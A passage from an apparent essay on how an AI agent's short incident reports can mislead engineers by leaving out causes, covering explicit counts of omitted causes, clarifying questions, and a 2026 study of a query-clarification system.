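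A designer cannot learn from any of this how common each kind of reader is. Zukerman and McConachy set students' tolerance for length and effort by trial and error, checking whether the resulting texts made sense, and they report no tests with students. A planner with five models is safer than one with a single model only if real readers resemble at least one of the five.

### Stating how much the report leaves out

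The agent can avoid having to make some of these predictions about the engineer by stating the missing information explicitly. If it reports that "latency was one of two causes", an engineer who believes it cannot conclude that latency was the only one. This holds at α = 1 and at α = 4, whether or not the engineer reasons about omissions, and even for the engineer who believed that double failures almost never happen.

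When there are more causes than a short report can hold, writing "two of five causes" also keeps the engineer from believing that the list is complete. The engineer is still uncertain about the other three, and so has a reason to open the full log that someone who thought the list was complete would not have.

A count can still mislead. An engineer who reads "two of five causes" will probably assume that the agent picked the two most important, and may put off dealing with the rest. If the agent listed the first two it detected, it should say so. An agent may also be unable to count every cause. One that cannot see the security log should write "the only cause I can see in the performance tests" instead of "the only cause". And people may disagree about what counts as one cause. A slow database query that made the latency test fail could be one cause or two, depending on whether the engineer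 is thinking about tests or repairs.

### Asking the engineer

Another remedy is to find out what the engineer has concluded. Moore and Paris argued in the early 1990s that feedback from users could make up for unreliable user models. The simplest version is to ask the engineer to restate what they concluded from the report. If 10% of engineers would otherwise lose 4.5 and asking catches 80% of them, asking is worth 0.1 × 0.8 × 4.5 = 0.36 per report, before subtracting the engineer's time.

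The agent learns more from a question that the engineer can't answer by repeating the explanation. If it asks "Why did I roll back?", the engineer can repeat "because the latency test failed", which is correct but doesn't reveal any false conclusion they may have drawn. "What will you change before the next release?" is better, because the answer "I'll speed up the checkout code" shows that the engineer's plan leaves out security. The agent may still misinterpret the answer, and it can't question people who read the report later or in a summary.

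Longer exchanges can narrow down a misunderstanding step by step. *PLEASQLARIFY* (Chan, Sevastjanova and El-Assady, 2026) presents a system that does this for database searches, with the roles reversed, so that the person is the speaker and the computer is the listener. Someone who types "What products do we sell?" may want only the product names, while the system tends to show every column of the sales table. The person doesn't know about this tendency, so they don't think to rule it out. Such problems are common even between people. In a collection of 2,459 conversations in which users asked experts to write database queries, 31.9% contained a request that needed clarification.

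The system works as follows:

1. A language model writes about 50 possible queries for the request.
2. The program runs them on a test database and groups those that return similar results.
3. It looks for features that set the groups apart, such as whether a query includes a particular column.
4. It asks the user a yes-or-no question about the most informative feature.
5. It discards the queries that don't fit the answer and repeats the process.

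The most informative feature is the one expected to remove the most uncertainty:

gain(Z) = H(before) − Σ P(answer v) · H(after answer v), summed over the possible answers v

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. Four equally likely meanings have an entropy of 2 bits. A question that splits them two and two removes 1 bit, while one that separates one meaning from the other three removes 0.81 bits on average. In tests with simulated users, this method often took only three to five questions to reach a set of queries with the same result, which was faster than choosing questions at random.

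Chan and colleagues also watched 12 computer science students and professionals use the system on five ambiguous requests. Participants completed 84% of the tasks, counting partial solutions. Four said they had not realised that a request was ambiguous until they saw other interpretations. One suddenly wondered whether films "lasting two hours" meant exactly two hours or longer. This is direct evidence that people can discover a misunderstanding they were unaware of when a system shows them the alternatives. However, the study had no comparison group, and all the participants could read database queries.

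The system could find only meanings among its original 50 queries. Seven of the 12 participants failed at least once to find the query they first had in mind, although they all settled for another that satisfied them. If the right answer is missing from a system's initial alternatives, good questions won't lead to it. The rollback agent would have the same problem if none of its guesses about the engineer's beliefs included the idea that the scanner blocks bad releases.

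Explanations also differ from database searches in that the listener doesn't know the answer. A database user shown several interpretations can recognise the one they meant, but an engineer shown "latency only" and "latency and security" cannot tell which is true, because the report was supposed to explain that. The agent can ask questions to find out what the engineer believes, but it still has to correct any mistakes.

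Questions also take time, and the fast-moving drone task left no room for them. Das and colleagues did not test what happens when the assistant misjudges what a person knows. They propose an experiment that separately varies how accurate the assistant's estimate is and how confident the assistant is in it. This would show when people can recover from an omission.

Until then, a rough calculation can help a designer decide when to ask. Suppose 10% of engineers reason at α = 4, the full report takes 0.5 more effort to read than the short one, and a question would reliably identify those engineers. Compared with a full report that takes no extra effort, giving everyone the short report loses 0.45 on average and giving everyone the full report loses 0.5. Asking first, and giving the full report only to those who need it, loses 0.05 plus the effort of answering the question, so it is the best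 choice if that effort is less than 0.4. If the full report takes only 0.1 more effort, answering the question has to take less than 0.09. In the rollback report, the missing information is "and a security alert fired", which takes less effort to read than almost any question would take to answer.
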